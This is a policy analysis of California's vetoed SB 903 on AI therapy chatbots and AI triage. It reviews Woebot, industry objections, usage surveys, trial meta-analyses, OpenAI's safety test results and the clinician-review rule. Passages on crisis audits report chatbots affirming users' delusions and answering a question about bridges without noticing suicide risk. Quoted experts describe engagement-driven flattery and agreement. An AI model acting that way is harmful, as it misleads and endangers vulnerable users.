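Woebot is the clearest example of how hard the route can be. It launched in 2017 as a chatbot that led users through cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. It used scripted replies and had some early trial evidence behind it. The company shut down the consumer app, which served roughly 1.5 million people, in 2025. The committee's staff, citing STAT News, attributed the closure to problems with the FDA's rules on marketing authorization and to competition from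 large language models such as ChatGPT. The founder's complaint, in STAT's report, was that AI was moving faster than regulators. (The Senate's floor analysts were still describing Woebot in the present tense more than a year later.)

Woebot's experience is discouraging for developers. It was a relatively cautious product with a large audience, and it struggled with the FDA while general-purpose chatbots competed for the same users without presenting themselves as treatment. But its experience is limited as evidence against SB 903. Competition from ChatGPT would have hurt Woebot under any rules, and the staff's account doesn't separate that harm from the effect of the FDA's requirements. Those requirements also applied before Padilla wrote his bill and still apply after the veto. SB 903 would have given companies one more reason to seek the FDA's permission, but from July it also offered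 clinician approval as an alternative.

### Makers of AI tools and telehealth companies

No maker of a consumer therapy chatbot registered a position, so the most direct account from a developer comes from the local press. A week after the bill passed, Vargas (2026) reported on a platform called AI Powered Therapist in *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits*. The platform's co-founder Stephanie Levitt, a licensed therapist, said it is designed to help people between therapy sessions, not to replace a therapist. It helps users work through worrying thoughts, can interpret a stressful text message for them, and has guidelines for recognizing when someone may need more help.

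Levitt's description is close to what the bill's supporters said AI should do, but selling a companion chatbot as an "AI Powered Therapist" would clearly have risked violating the advertising ban. The chatbot's functions are harder to classify. Explaining what a friend's curt message might mean isn't clearly treatment. Working through worrying thoughts could be treatment if a therapist assigns it to a patient with an anxiety disorder, and in that case the therapist could have approved it. The guidelines for people who need more help are reassuring only if the software can follow them reliably, which the bill's supporters doubted.

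Descriptions of Wysa also differ. The Assembly privacy committee's staff described it as AI support for people between sessions with a human therapist. In the same document, the psychologists' and family therapists' associations counted it among the "AI Therapists", as Padilla's office had. Both descriptions could be accurate, since some people can use an app alongside treatment while others get no other help.

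OpenAI's comments in the August news coverage were about suicidal ChatGPT users and did not address SB 903, so they indicate neither support for the bill nor opposition to it. The company said it recommends that such users speak to a professional and directs them to resources such as the 988 hotline, CalMatters reported.

Telehealth companies probably had more at stake in the direct-communication rule than makers of consumer apps. They connect patients with clinicians online, so their services fit more naturally within the clinical settings the rule covered. Teladoc Health, TimelyCare and the trade group ATA Action opposed the bill unless Padilla amended it. The Assembly's analyses quote other opponents' letters but not theirs, so it's hard to tell which amendments the three wanted or whether the summer's changes satisfied them.

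TechNet and CalChamber made the most detailed objection to the rule, in a joint letter that the Senate privacy committee's staff quoted in April. They wrote that clinicians increasingly use AI between sessions for guided journaling, goal tracking and structured reflection. They argued that these tools can improve continuity of care and outcomes but "would likely be swept into the bill's broad definition" of therapeutic communication, which would effectively prohibit them. They proposed allowing AI to support clinical care wherever a licensed professional "remains the ultimate decision-maker".

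This was a reasonable objection at the time. The April definition included interactions meant to understand or reflect a client's thoughts, which is more or less what a guided journal does. The wellness exception might have exempted some of these tools, but a clinic could not have been sure. Padilla then fixed most of the problem through amendments. The June amendments narrowed the definition, and the July amendments let a clinician approve the tool, which is close to what the two groups had asked for. Assembly staff nevertheless reprinted part of the April letter in their August analyses, including the claim that the bill "prohibits or severely limits" many beneficial uses. By then TechNet's public complaint was that clinician review would delay intake and screening.

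### Would the rule have held back better chatbots?

The innovation argument is stronger than opponents made it in their letters. SB 903 restricted AI by use, regardless of how well it worked. Outside the FDA route, a chatbot that reliably helped people with mild depression would have faced the same rule as one that made them worse, however good its maker's evidence. AI is also changing much faster than state law. A rule that suited the chatbots of 2026 could easily have stayed in force after they were replaced, and although the boards could have written regulations, they could not have removed a use from the list.

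If better chatbots arrive and clinics can't easily use them, patients lose the potential benefits that Hipgrave and colleagues listed, such as affordability, constant availability and support in many languages. Some people may also find a machine easier to confide in, so a patient who hides their drinking from a therapist might admit it to a chatbot. The Senate's analysts cited a 2014 study by Gale Lucas and colleagues in which participants who believed they were interacting with a computer were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a human was operating it.

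The bill could also have made better tools harder to develop. In April, the hospital and medical associations asked for the bill to explicitly allow research and development of AI for mental health. Padilla responded in June by exempting research, but only at academic and nonprofit institutions. A start-up could have worked with a university, but a company testing a new version with a clinic's patients would have needed clinicians' approval. Opponents had also warned that a flat ban on training AI with psychotherapy data could halt work on improved tools. In June, Padilla limited the ban to uses that other laws forbid.

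Companies would also have had to deal with other states' rules, because a handful of states have followed Illinois with similar restrictions, according to CalMatters. A large company can adapt its product to each state, but a small one may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. California is the largest state market it could lose.

The most serious risk was that people would turn to worse chatbots. General-purpose chatbots are mostly free, available all day and don't require insurance. CalMatters reported research showing that companionship and "therapy" had been the top use of chatbots over the previous two years. It also reported estimates that one in eight teenagers and young adults use them for mental health help. If a clinic had dropped its supervised chatbot because nobody had time to approve it, some patients would probably have asked ChatGPT instead, and the direct-communication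 rule would almost certainly not have applied to that conversation.

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CalMatters that people turn to general chatbots "because they have unmet needs". The companies' business model is then to maximize engagement, she said, "including by manipulative tactics" such as praise and agreement. Her warning helps the supporters' case for regulation, but it also means that driving patients from a supervised tool to an unsupervised one could harm them.

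It's hard to say how often this would have happened. Most people who confide in ChatGPT have probably never had access to a chatbot through a clinic, so the rule would have taken nothing away from them. The risk is greatest for patients who already have a therapist and want help between sessions, but clinician approval would also have been easiest to get for them.

### The supporters' reply

The bill's sponsors denied that they were trying to keep AI out of mental health care. The psychologists' and family therapists' associations wrote that SB 903 "does not prohibit the use of AI" but makes sure a human oversees it. From April, the bill's statement of purpose recognized that AI could expand clinical capacity if people use it safely, ethically and legally. After July, this was a fairly good answer to the claim that the rule would shut out better chatbots, because a clinician convinced by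 a new tool could approve it, and a company that wanted its chatbot to work without a clinician could take its evidence to the FDA.

Many people outside the bill's coalition also supported requiring that evidence. The Assembly privacy committee's staff wrote that calls for strong FDA regulation and adequate safeguards, especially for young people and people in crisis, were "nearly universal across experts". Drug companies have to show that a treatment is safe and effective before they sell it, and few people consider that unreasonable. The comparison is imperfect because a drug stays the same after approval, while a chatbot's maker may want to update it every few months.

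Supporters could point to other legislation to address the danger that users would move to general-purpose chatbots. SB 243 was already in force, and in June 2026 lawmakers were considering AB 1988, by Assembly Member Gail Pellerin. Under that bill, if a user repeatedly stated an intent to harm themselves or others within 72 hours, the operator would suspend the user's account until a human reviewed it. Padilla's own SB 300 would have put further duties on operators. These rules apply to how a chatbot behaves, whatever its maker calls it, so they are better suited to ChatGPT than SB 903 was. They don't fully answer the objection, since a general-purpose chatbot with a suicide protocol may still be a poor substitute for a tool that a therapist has chosen.

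Padilla had also tried a slower approach with SB 579 in 2025, which would have created a state working group to evaluate AI in mental health settings and determine what role it should play. The group might have produced rules with more room for new evidence, but the bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee.

Some of the supporters' reasons had little to do with how well chatbots perform. Padilla and his allies wanted to protect licensed professionals from being displaced by AI, CalMatters reported. Padilla also argued that therapy depends on things only a human can bring, including trust and empathy. If that is right, no improvement in the technology would justify letting a chatbot treat patients alone. But his bill would have allowed this for chatbots the FDA had approved or cleared. That exemption makes sense only if trials could show that some chatbots are good enough to work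 without a therapist.

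## What studies show about the safety and benefit of therapy chatbots

Randomized trials suggest that mental health chatbots relieve depression somewhat over a few weeks, at least among the kinds of people who join trials. Researchers testing how chatbots respond to signs of a crisis have also found some dangerous replies. Supporters of SB 903 talked mostly about the dangers, and opponents about the benefits. News stories about the bill also reported that large numbers of people already confide in chatbots.

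### How many people use chatbots for mental health

The estimate that one in eight teenagers and young adults turn to chatbots for mental health help comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025, and 13.1 percent said they had turned to generative AI for help with sadness, anger or nerves. That is a share of all English speakers of that age with internet access, including those who had never used a chatbot. The question also covers a lot of ordinary unhappiness, so someone who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam counts the same as someone who tells it about their depression every night.

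The estimate was already out of date when CalMatters repeated it in August 2026. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* that the share had risen to 19.2 percent in a similar survey of 1,009 people from November 2025. The new question also included feeling stressed, which may explain some of the increase. Newer users also seem to ask for advice less often. Among those who had asked for advice, the share who did so at least monthly fell from 65.5 to 42.8 percent. In both surveys, these at-least-monthly users made up between 8 and 9 percent of all young people, so regular use may hardly have grown.

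In the same survey, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have also asked a chatbot about it (27.7 percent had). This is some evidence against the argument that chatbots mainly serve people who can't get care. Almost two thirds of users had told nobody about it, so a therapist may often not know what a chatbot has been telling a patient.

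For adults, the Assembly privacy committee's staff relied on a survey by Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues, described in Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (2025). All 499 respondents, recruited through the online platform Prolific, had an ongoing mental health condition and had already used a large language model, and 48.7 percent used one for mental health support. The staff reported this as nearly half of respondents with mental health challenges but left out that all of them had already used a large language model, which almost certainly raises the figure. The share was 24 percent in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, a preprint whose sample matched US adults by age, sex and race.

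About 63 percent of the chatbot users in Rousmaniere's survey said the chatbot had improved their mental health, though people who found it useless had probably stopped using it. Nine percent reported a harmful or inappropriate reply, and four people said a chatbot had encouraged harmful behavior. Sentio reports those four as less than 1 percent, which is correct only as a share of all 499 respondents. They are about 1.6 percent of the roughly 243 who used a chatbot for support.

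The figure of 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week is calculated from an OpenAI estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies that percentage to roughly 800 million weekly users. Planning or intent is narrower than the "thoughts of suicide" in CalMatters' version, so the number of users who mention such thoughts is probably higher. However, false positives could inflate the estimate. OpenAI warned that it has to tolerate some of them to catch enough real cases, and a system that wrongly flagged one in a thousand users would flag about 800,000 people by mistake.

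Even a perfect count wouldn't measure harm, because suicidal thoughts are common anyway. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 federal survey in which one in five high school students had considered attempting suicide. The 1.2 million could include people whom ChatGPT helped, people it made worse and people it didn't affect. One of Rousmaniere's respondents credited a chatbot with pulling them back from suicide, while the Raine family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT pushed a user toward it. To measure harm, researchers would have to find out what happened to users afterward and compare them with similar people who hadn't used a chatbot.

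### Woebot and Therabot

Randomized trials make that kind of comparison, though mostly for symptoms of depression and anxiety. The best-known early trial tested Woebot, the scripted app that closed in 2025. In 2017, Kathleen Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomly assigned 70 college students to use either Woebot or a self-help e-book for two weeks. Depression fell further in the Woebot group, with an effect size of 0.44, according to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of such studies. An effect size is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the usual spread in people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

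In a two-week trial, Woebot's users had significantly lower depression than the comparison group. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that anxiety did not differ significantly between the two groups. The Assembly privacy committee's staff wrote, incorrectly, that Woebot's users had significantly lower anxiety as well. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since Woebot chose from prepared replies and two weeks is too short to tell whether an improvement lasts.

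Therabot, which composes its own replies, did much better. Researchers at Dartmouth College gave people access to it for four weeks and compared them with people on a waitlist. The participants had major depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025) reports 106 participants, but that seems to count only those who got the chatbot. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) lists 210 in all.

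*Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, an article by Campbell on the American Psychoanalytic Association's website, reports an effect size for depression of about 0.85 after four weeks and 0.90 after eight. For anxiety, it was 0.79 and 0.84. These are large effects, and they had not faded a month after the four-week treatment ended. They may be somewhat inflated because the comparison group was on a waitlist. People on a waitlist know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make almost any treatment look better than it would against an alternative such as a book or another app.

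In their letter to the Assembly privacy committee, the psychologists' and family therapists' associations named Therabot among the "AI Therapists" that worried them. If they meant Dartmouth's chatbot, they named the product that probably has the strongest evidence of benefit. But Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health", because of the range of high-risk situations it might face, and his colleague Nicholas Jacobson called for "diligent oversight". Their reasoning is close to that behind the bill's clinician review rule, even though they had reason to promote their own chatbot.

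### The trials and reviews of 2026

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant to the advertising ban because it compared a chatbot sold as therapy with one that isn't. The researchers assigned 147 adults to one of three groups for three weeks. One group used ChatMind, a generative app that guides people toward small practical steps. Another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third got no intervention.

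Both chatbots reduced depression on a standard questionnaire by similar amounts compared with no treatment, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. More people completed all nine sessions with ChatGPT (62 percent) than with ChatMind (39 percent).

This small pilot, which recruited partly through a wellness app owned by ChatMind's parent company, can't establish that the two chatbots are equally good. But it doesn't support the idea that a product marketed as therapy is more dangerous, or more useful, than a general-purpose chatbot. SB 903's advertising ban would have treated the two kinds of product very differently. The result also slightly weakens the opposing worry that people who lose a specialized tool will end up with something worse, at least for people with fairly mild problems.

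Readers can easily conclude too much from a single trial of this size, so researchers pool trials in meta-analyses. Sohn and colleagues combined the widest range of trials, including many with people who had no particular symptoms at the start. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes only trials of chatbots that use cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) in adults with at least mild symptoms. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) used narrower criteria in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, and only ten trials met them. A fourth review, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, covers 11 trials and 2,220 people.

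| Review | Trials | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | 39 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Gong and colleagues | 29 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 11 | 0.46, but the margin of error includes zero | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 0.40 | No significant effect |

The estimates for depression are fairly consistent. At an effect size of 0.31, the average chatbot user ends up less depressed than about 62 percent of the comparison group, and at 0.55, less depressed than about 71 percent. The benefit is modest, but a cheap tool that reaches millions of people could still do a lot of good.

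Whether the benefit lasts is less clear. When Gong and colleagues looked at the trials that followed people up after treatment, the effect on depression had shrunk to 0.32 and the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, partly because participants usually know whether they got the chatbot and then rate their own symptoms. They also calculated the range in which the true effect of a similar chatbot in a new setting would probably fall, and for depression it ran from a very large benefit to slight harm. (The range became narrower, and entirely beneficial, when they removed five outlying trials.)

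The reviews contain little evidence on whether newer AI is better. Of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues included, 31 tested chatbots that retrieve prepared replies, and only eight tested generative ones. Gong and colleagues found similar effects on depression for chatbots that follow fixed rules (0.59) and for those that use AI (0.52), but their AI group includes some fairly old technology. Therabot's result suggests that generative chatbots could do much better, though it would be more convincing if another team reproduced it.

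### Are chatbots about half as effective as therapy?

The Assembly privacy committee's staff wrote that the effects of therapy chatbots are "roughly half" those of traditional CBT. Their source was a blog post from a company called Build MVP Fast. No scholarly study seems to have established the figure.

Campbell's article comes closest to a scholarly source. Campbell, a medical student who used ChatGPT to help summarize the research, compared an effect size of 0.25 to 0.33 for chatbots on depression with 0.85 for psychotherapy. That would make chatbots about a third as effective. Using the estimate by Gong and colleagues would make them nearly two thirds as effective, and using Therabot's result would make them equally effective. These ratios are weak evidence because they compare different patients, treatment lengths and control groups, and Campbell's figure for psychotherapy comes from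 an analysis published in 1980.

Comparing chatbots with therapists properly requires trials that randomly assign people to one or the other, and there are very few. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews and named the lack of comparison with traditional therapy as one of the main gaps. There is at least one exception, a four-week trial in which Woebot was "noninferior" to a CBT group led by a clinician, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin the researchers considered acceptable. The review that describes this trial gives no effect size, so it can't support the staff's figure of "half", and if anything the result suggests a smaller gap. The staff should have presented the figure as a guess.

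Other researchers have compared how skillfully chatbots and humans conduct a session, which is easier to test than whether patients recover. Psychiatric News (2025) reported a study in which a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each treated the same role-playing patient by text. Seventy-five mental health professionals then rated the transcripts without knowing that one came from AI. Forty-three percent rated the psychiatrist as very skillful, compared with 16 percent for ChatGPT. The comparison is limited because it used a model from 2022 and only one psychiatrist.

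PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes a later experiment in which a chatbot came closer to matching human therapists. Of its 65 CBT sessions, 30 reached the usual standard for acceptable competence, 40 points out of 66. Human therapists in earlier research averaged 40.3, barely above that standard. The chatbot's main weakness was its inconsistency, which surprised the researchers. A patient could get a competent session one day and a bad one the next, and might not be able to tell the difference.

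### How chatbots respond to signs of a crisis

The best-known safety audit is *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), by Jared Moore and colleagues in a Stanford-led team. They tested both general models and chatbots presented as therapists. In one experiment, they described people with various conditions and asked the models, for example, whether they would be willing to work closely with each person. The models expressed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than toward people with depression.

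In another experiment, the team sent chatbots messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, mania and other serious problems. Some chatbots went along with delusions instead of gently questioning them. When a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges, some simply answered the question. A trained therapist would be expected to notice the possible connection and ask about it.

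This is good evidence for the co-sponsors' claim that AI tools "cannot reliably identify or respond to crises", if the emphasis is on "reliably". It doesn't support their explanation that such failures follow from the way AI works. If that were true, newer models should keep failing in the same way.

OpenAI's own tests from October 2025 suggest that training can greatly reduce the failures. The version of GPT-5 released that August met the company's standards in 27 percent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about problems such as psychosis and mania, and the updated version did so in 92 percent. On a similar set about suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77 to 91 percent. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared replies from different models also found that the new GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o.

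OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the conversations and ran the tests, so these results deserve less trust than an outside audit would. It picked conversations in which a model was likely to fail, so bad replies should be less common in ordinary use than in the tests. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, which shows that even experts partly disagree about what a good reply is.

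A jump this large means that an audit of chatbots can be out of date within months, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base a lasting law on one. But the August version was already in public use when it did so badly on psychosis and mania, and its users had no way of knowing. That is a decent argument for making companies test such systems before release. SB 903 would have encouraged this testing only through the FDA exemption.

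The treatment trials add little evidence about safety. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but only 104 people in their trial used a chatbot, for three weeks, and none of them was in psychiatric treatment. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15 percent a week, a group that size would be expected to have less than one conversation with signs of suicidal planning or intent during the trial. Such a trial could easily miss a serious fault in how a chatbot responds to these conversations.

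### What clinicians and users believe

Nearly all the psychiatrists and counselors in a survey that NBC New York reported in February 2026 feared harm from companion chatbots. Their fears are informed, because clinicians like them see the patients who are most likely to come to harm. But they are less likely to see people a chatbot helped who never needed an appointment, and they have a professional stake in whether chatbots are found to be safe and useful.

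In the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7 percent of young users who had asked a chatbot for advice found it helpful, although most said only "somewhat". McBain and colleagues point out that flattery could explain some of this. Users may well give good ratings to a chatbot that agrees with everything they believe.

Psychologists seem fairly confident that they won't be replaced. In an April 2026 poll by the American Psychological Association, only 24 percent thought patients would one day prefer chatbots to human professionals. The poll had 1,242 responses and a completion rate of 6.3 percent, so psychologists with strong views about AI may be overrepresented.

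### Why the trials and the audits can both be right

A chatbot can help most of its users a little and still give a few of them terrible advice. Trials measure the average change in a group, while audits test for the worst replies, so both can be accurate even when their findings differ. If a chatbot eased depression in several hundred people and encouraged one person's delusions, a trial would probably still show a benefit, and an audit could find the harmful conversation.

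They also tend to test different products. Most trials test apps that choose from prepared replies. These apps can be dull and repetitive, but they are unlikely to give a reply nobody has checked. The Stanford-led team tested language models that compose their replies. Therabot and ChatMind are also generative, but people used them in studies where researchers were responsible for participants' welfare. ChatMind also automatically directed users to a helpline if they mentioned self-harm. Someone talking to a character on an entertainment app, with no researcher involved, may have no such protection.

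The severity of patients' conditions matters at least as much. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, an opinion article, points out that trials often leave out people with severe or high-risk conditions, who are the people the audits are about. The Assembly privacy committee's staff wrote that the benefits typically appear in people with low to moderate problems. Sohn and colleagues, however, found larger effects on depression among people with a clinical condition or raised symptoms than among people with neither, and Therabot's participants had serious symptoms. But the clinical group in the Sohn review includes people with diabetes, arthritis or Parkinson's disease, so its finding doesn't show that chatbots work for patients who are suicidal or psychotic.

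Finally, most studies of generative chatbots will test models that companies replace before the results are published, because running and publishing a trial takes much longer than updating a product. Kuta and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as ChatGPT's default by the time their paper came out.

### Claims that the studies don't test

TechNet and CalChamber argued that using AI tools between sessions improves continuity of care and outcomes. The committee's staff cited a study that seems to support them, in which people were three times as likely to complete therapy sessions when they used Wysa's tools in between. The study evaluated a service for health care workers during the COVID-19 pandemic and was not a randomized trial. People motivated enough to use an app between sessions may also be more likely to attend them, so the app may not have caused the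 difference.

Supporters' case for clinician review has a similar gap, because none of these trials randomly assigned people to the same chatbot with and without a clinician's approval. Therabot's developers clearly believe in oversight, and it is plausible that a chatbot is safer when a therapist has approved it for a particular patient. A trial to test this would be quite easy to design, and it would also show how much the approval step delays or discourages treatment.

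The studies also don't test whether calling a chatbot a therapist does any harm. The best argument for the advertising ban was that people who think they already have a therapist may stop looking for one. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same chatbot under different names and comparing how many people in each seek human care. Recent contact with a physician is associated with more chatbot use, which is mildly reassuring, but this finding doesn't show which came first, and it concerns chatbots in general rather than ones sold as therapy.

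The biggest unknown is whether a ban changes what happens to patients, because none of the trials, audits or surveys compares people in states that restrict AI therapy with people in states that don't. Illinois has restricted it since August 2025, so researchers could study whether residents now see therapists more often, switch to general-purpose chatbots or go without help. Going without help would be the worst outcome for people with mild depression, whom even the older chatbots seem to help.

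## Clinician review of AI triage and screening

SB 903's final text required a licensed professional to review and approve any AI decision about how urgently a patient needed to start therapy or what kind would suit them. This became the bill's most contested rule. Technology companies, hospitals and doctors all objected to it, and Newsom later cited routine screening in his veto message.

The rule applied to any individual, corporation or entity, so it covered health plans and referral websites as well as therapists in private practice.

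### From a flat ban to clinician review

The January text had no triage rule. On April 7, Padilla added one that barred AI, even with a clinician's approval, from assessing a person's symptoms to determine the urgency, clinical nature or appropriate level of their need for psychotherapy. This was odd, because the same list let AI generate diagnoses and treatment plans if a licensed professional approved them.

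The National Union of Healthcare Workers, which had become a co-sponsor by April, was probably a major reason for the addition. Its director of public policy, Benjamin Eichert, later explained to reporters why those provisions were proposed.

The ban survived the June 8 amendments. Eight days later, staff of the Assembly Business and Professions Committee warned that it might stop clinics from using AI to "effectively prioritize patients in crisis". In their analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, the staff attributed the concern to "multiple stakeholders" without naming any. They agreed that AI should not diagnose patients or interfere with a clinician's judgment, but asked Padilla to allow "valuable triage functions" that did not replace a human's assessment.

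Padilla did so on July 2. Under amendments he had agreed on with the Assembly privacy committee, AI could perform triage or screening if a licensed professional reviewed and approved it. The August 21 amendments then listed three things that AI could do without prior approval:

- Recommend that someone who expresses serious mental health concerns talk to a licensed professional about whether they need psychotherapy.
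- Give a person a standardized screening questionnaire, score it by the questionnaire's own rules, and send the answers and score to a licensed professional.
- Schedule appointments, send reminders and explain how to prepare for a visit, as long as this involves no triage.

The enrolled text, the version that went to the governor, contains all three. Under that text, AI could score a questionnaire but not interpret it on its own.

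Some legislators may not have known how much the rule had changed, because the Assembly Appropriations Committee's August 5 analysis still described an outright ban on AI triage.

### One depression questionnaire under five versions

Suppose a patient fills in the PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, on a health plan's website. It has nine questions and is scored from 0 to 27. The patient scores 16, which by the usual cutoffs suggests moderately severe depression. On the last question, which asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, the patient ticks "several days". AI software then suggests self-help, therapy or an urgent appointment.

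| Version | Could AI add up the score? | Could AI suggest one of the three options? |
|---|---|---|
| January 21 | No triage rule | No triage rule |
| April 7 | Doubtful | No |
| June 8 | Doubtful, unless the FDA had cleared the tool | No, unless the FDA had cleared the tool |
| July 2 | Yes, with a clinician's approval | Yes, with a clinician's approval |
| August 21 | Yes, if a clinician receives the answers and score | Yes, with a clinician's approval |

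In January, the bill's limits on AI use applied only to licensed professionals. A therapist using the software would have had to approve any therapeutic recommendation, but a health plan running the same software itself would probably not have been covered.

In April, the bill would not have let the plan use AI to choose among the three options. Even letting AI add up the depression score was doubtful, because the total is arguably an "assessment result", which needed a clinician's approval, and arguably detects a mental state, which the bill then prohibited outright.

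The June version of the bill exempted all FDA-cleared tools from this requirement. The narrower FDA exemption that remained after July covered therapeutic conversations but not triage, so even a cleared triage tool would have needed a clinician's approval.

Under the final text, the software could have added up the 16 points overnight and sent the answers to a clinician, but it would have needed a clinician's approval before telling the patient to try self-help or to come in urgently.

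This example also shows why someone might want the rule. Software that used only the total would probably have put this patient in the ordinary queue for therapy. A clinician reading the nine answers would be more likely to notice the last one and call in the morning. Better software would also check that answer, and could respond at midnight instead of the next morning.

### Gaps in the August exceptions

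The questionnaire exception applied only if the AI did not use the answers or score to "assess, evaluate, advise, inform, or make any decision" about the patient's condition or need for therapy. The word "inform" made the exception very narrow. For example, a clinician with 200 completed questionnaires would want to start with the patients who mentioned suicide. The exception would not have covered software that put those patients first, because it would be using their answers to inform a decision about urgency.

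That is close to the use committee staff had wanted to protect in June. The bill didn't specify whether a clinician could approve the sorting method once, in advance, or had to approve each patient's place in the queue. The sorting could still have been lawful with one-time approval, but there would have been little point in automating it with case-by-case approval. This ambiguity mattered as much for triage as for chatbots that talk to patients.

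The exception for recommending a professional has a similar gap. It applies to an "articulated expression" of serious concerns, and ticking a box might not count as one. It also doesn't mention crisis hotlines. A website that shows the 988 number only to people who tick the last question is arguably assessing them, which it wouldn't be if it showed everyone the number. A licensing board seems very unlikely to punish a clinic for that, especially since SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Still, a cautious lawyer might have advised a clinic to show the number to everyone.

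The questionnaire also had to be standardized. An AI interviewer that asked its own follow-up questions would have needed approval, even if it caught problems that the PHQ-9 misses. The PHQ-9 measures depression and provides little information about mania, psychosis or heavy drinking.

The bill also limited who could give the approval. Its list of licensed professionals included supervised trainees and social work interns, so a clinic would not have needed a senior psychologist to check every result. But it included physicians only if they devoted, or the patient reasonably believed they devoted, a substantial portion of their time to psychiatry. That left out most family doctors, who do a lot of routine depression screening. If a family practice had used AI to decide which patients to refer for therapy, its doctors might not have been able to approve the results. An addiction clinic could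 have had the same difficulty, since the list no longer named alcohol and drug counselors.

This was probably an oversight. Padilla took the psychiatry condition from an existing legal definition of a psychotherapist. The condition makes sense for treatment but fits screening poorly, because patients are often screened before they have met any mental health specialist.

### The objections from technology companies, hospitals and doctors

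Robert Boykin, TechNet's executive director for California, wrote in a statement for CalMatters' *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice, California Lawmakers Try to Set Some Limits* that every county in the state is short of behavioral health workers. He argued that the bill "still puts a clinician bottleneck" in the way of intake and screening software that gets patients into care sooner.

Boykin was describing the July text. The August 21 exceptions, added about two weeks later, removed the bottleneck for scheduling and scoring questionnaires. It remained for telling the patient what to do next, which is probably the step that matters most to his members.

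The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association had made a similar objection before the July 1 hearing, when the flat ban was still in the bill. They wrote to the Assembly privacy committee that the bill would hold back AI used for screening and scheduling, which they said guides patients "to the right care at the right time". They argued that such tools "support, rather than replace, the judgment of a licensed provider", and they wanted the bill to make that distinction. They had already proposed striking several provisions from that part of the bill.

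Padilla amended the bill to address most of the two associations' concerns. Scheduling tools no longer needed approval, and screening tools could perform most of their functions as long as a clinician made or approved the decision. Both associations nevertheless remained listed as opponents.

The associations' argument about judgment can also be used against them. If a tool supports a clinician's judgment, a clinician is already looking at its output, and a duty to review and approve that output adds little work. The duty would add a lot of work only if the tool often acted without a clinician. The associations could answer that the clinician's judgment comes later, at the first appointment, and that the tool only determines how soon that appointment happens. This is a good answer for most patients, but a much weaker one for someone in danger whom the tool has given a six-week wait or sent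 to a self-help page with no appointment.

The associations had also asked in April for a law that would "reinforce—not constrain" the clinician's role as the final decision-maker. Another 2026 bill, Mia Bonta's AB 1979, came closer to that. According to the Board of Behavioral Sciences, it would have required health facilities, clinics and group practices to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It would also have prohibited AI from independently performing clinical functions that legally require a license, and from directing unlicensed staff to perform them. Under that bill, a clinic could have let AI suggest an urgency level without a separate approval for each patient, provided the suggestion didn't count as one of those functions.

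### How large the bottleneck might have been

If a hypothetical clinic screened 200 people a day and a clinician spent three minutes reviewing each result, the reviews would take ten hours a day. That is longer than one clinician's working day and enough time for about ten therapy sessions.

Without software, a clinician who spent 15 minutes on the phone with each person would need 50 hours for the same 200 screenings. AI with clinician review would take ten hours more than AI alone, so Boykin's bottleneck is real for clinics that would otherwise automate the whole process. But a clinic that still does intake by phone would have saved 40 hours by switching to AI, even with the review SB 903 required.

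Reviews might also become shorter than three minutes. A busy clinician who agrees with the software nearly every time could easily start approving results after a glance. At ten seconds each, 200 reviews would take about 33 minutes. That would remove most of the bottleneck and most of the protection. The bill set no standard for how careful a review had to be.

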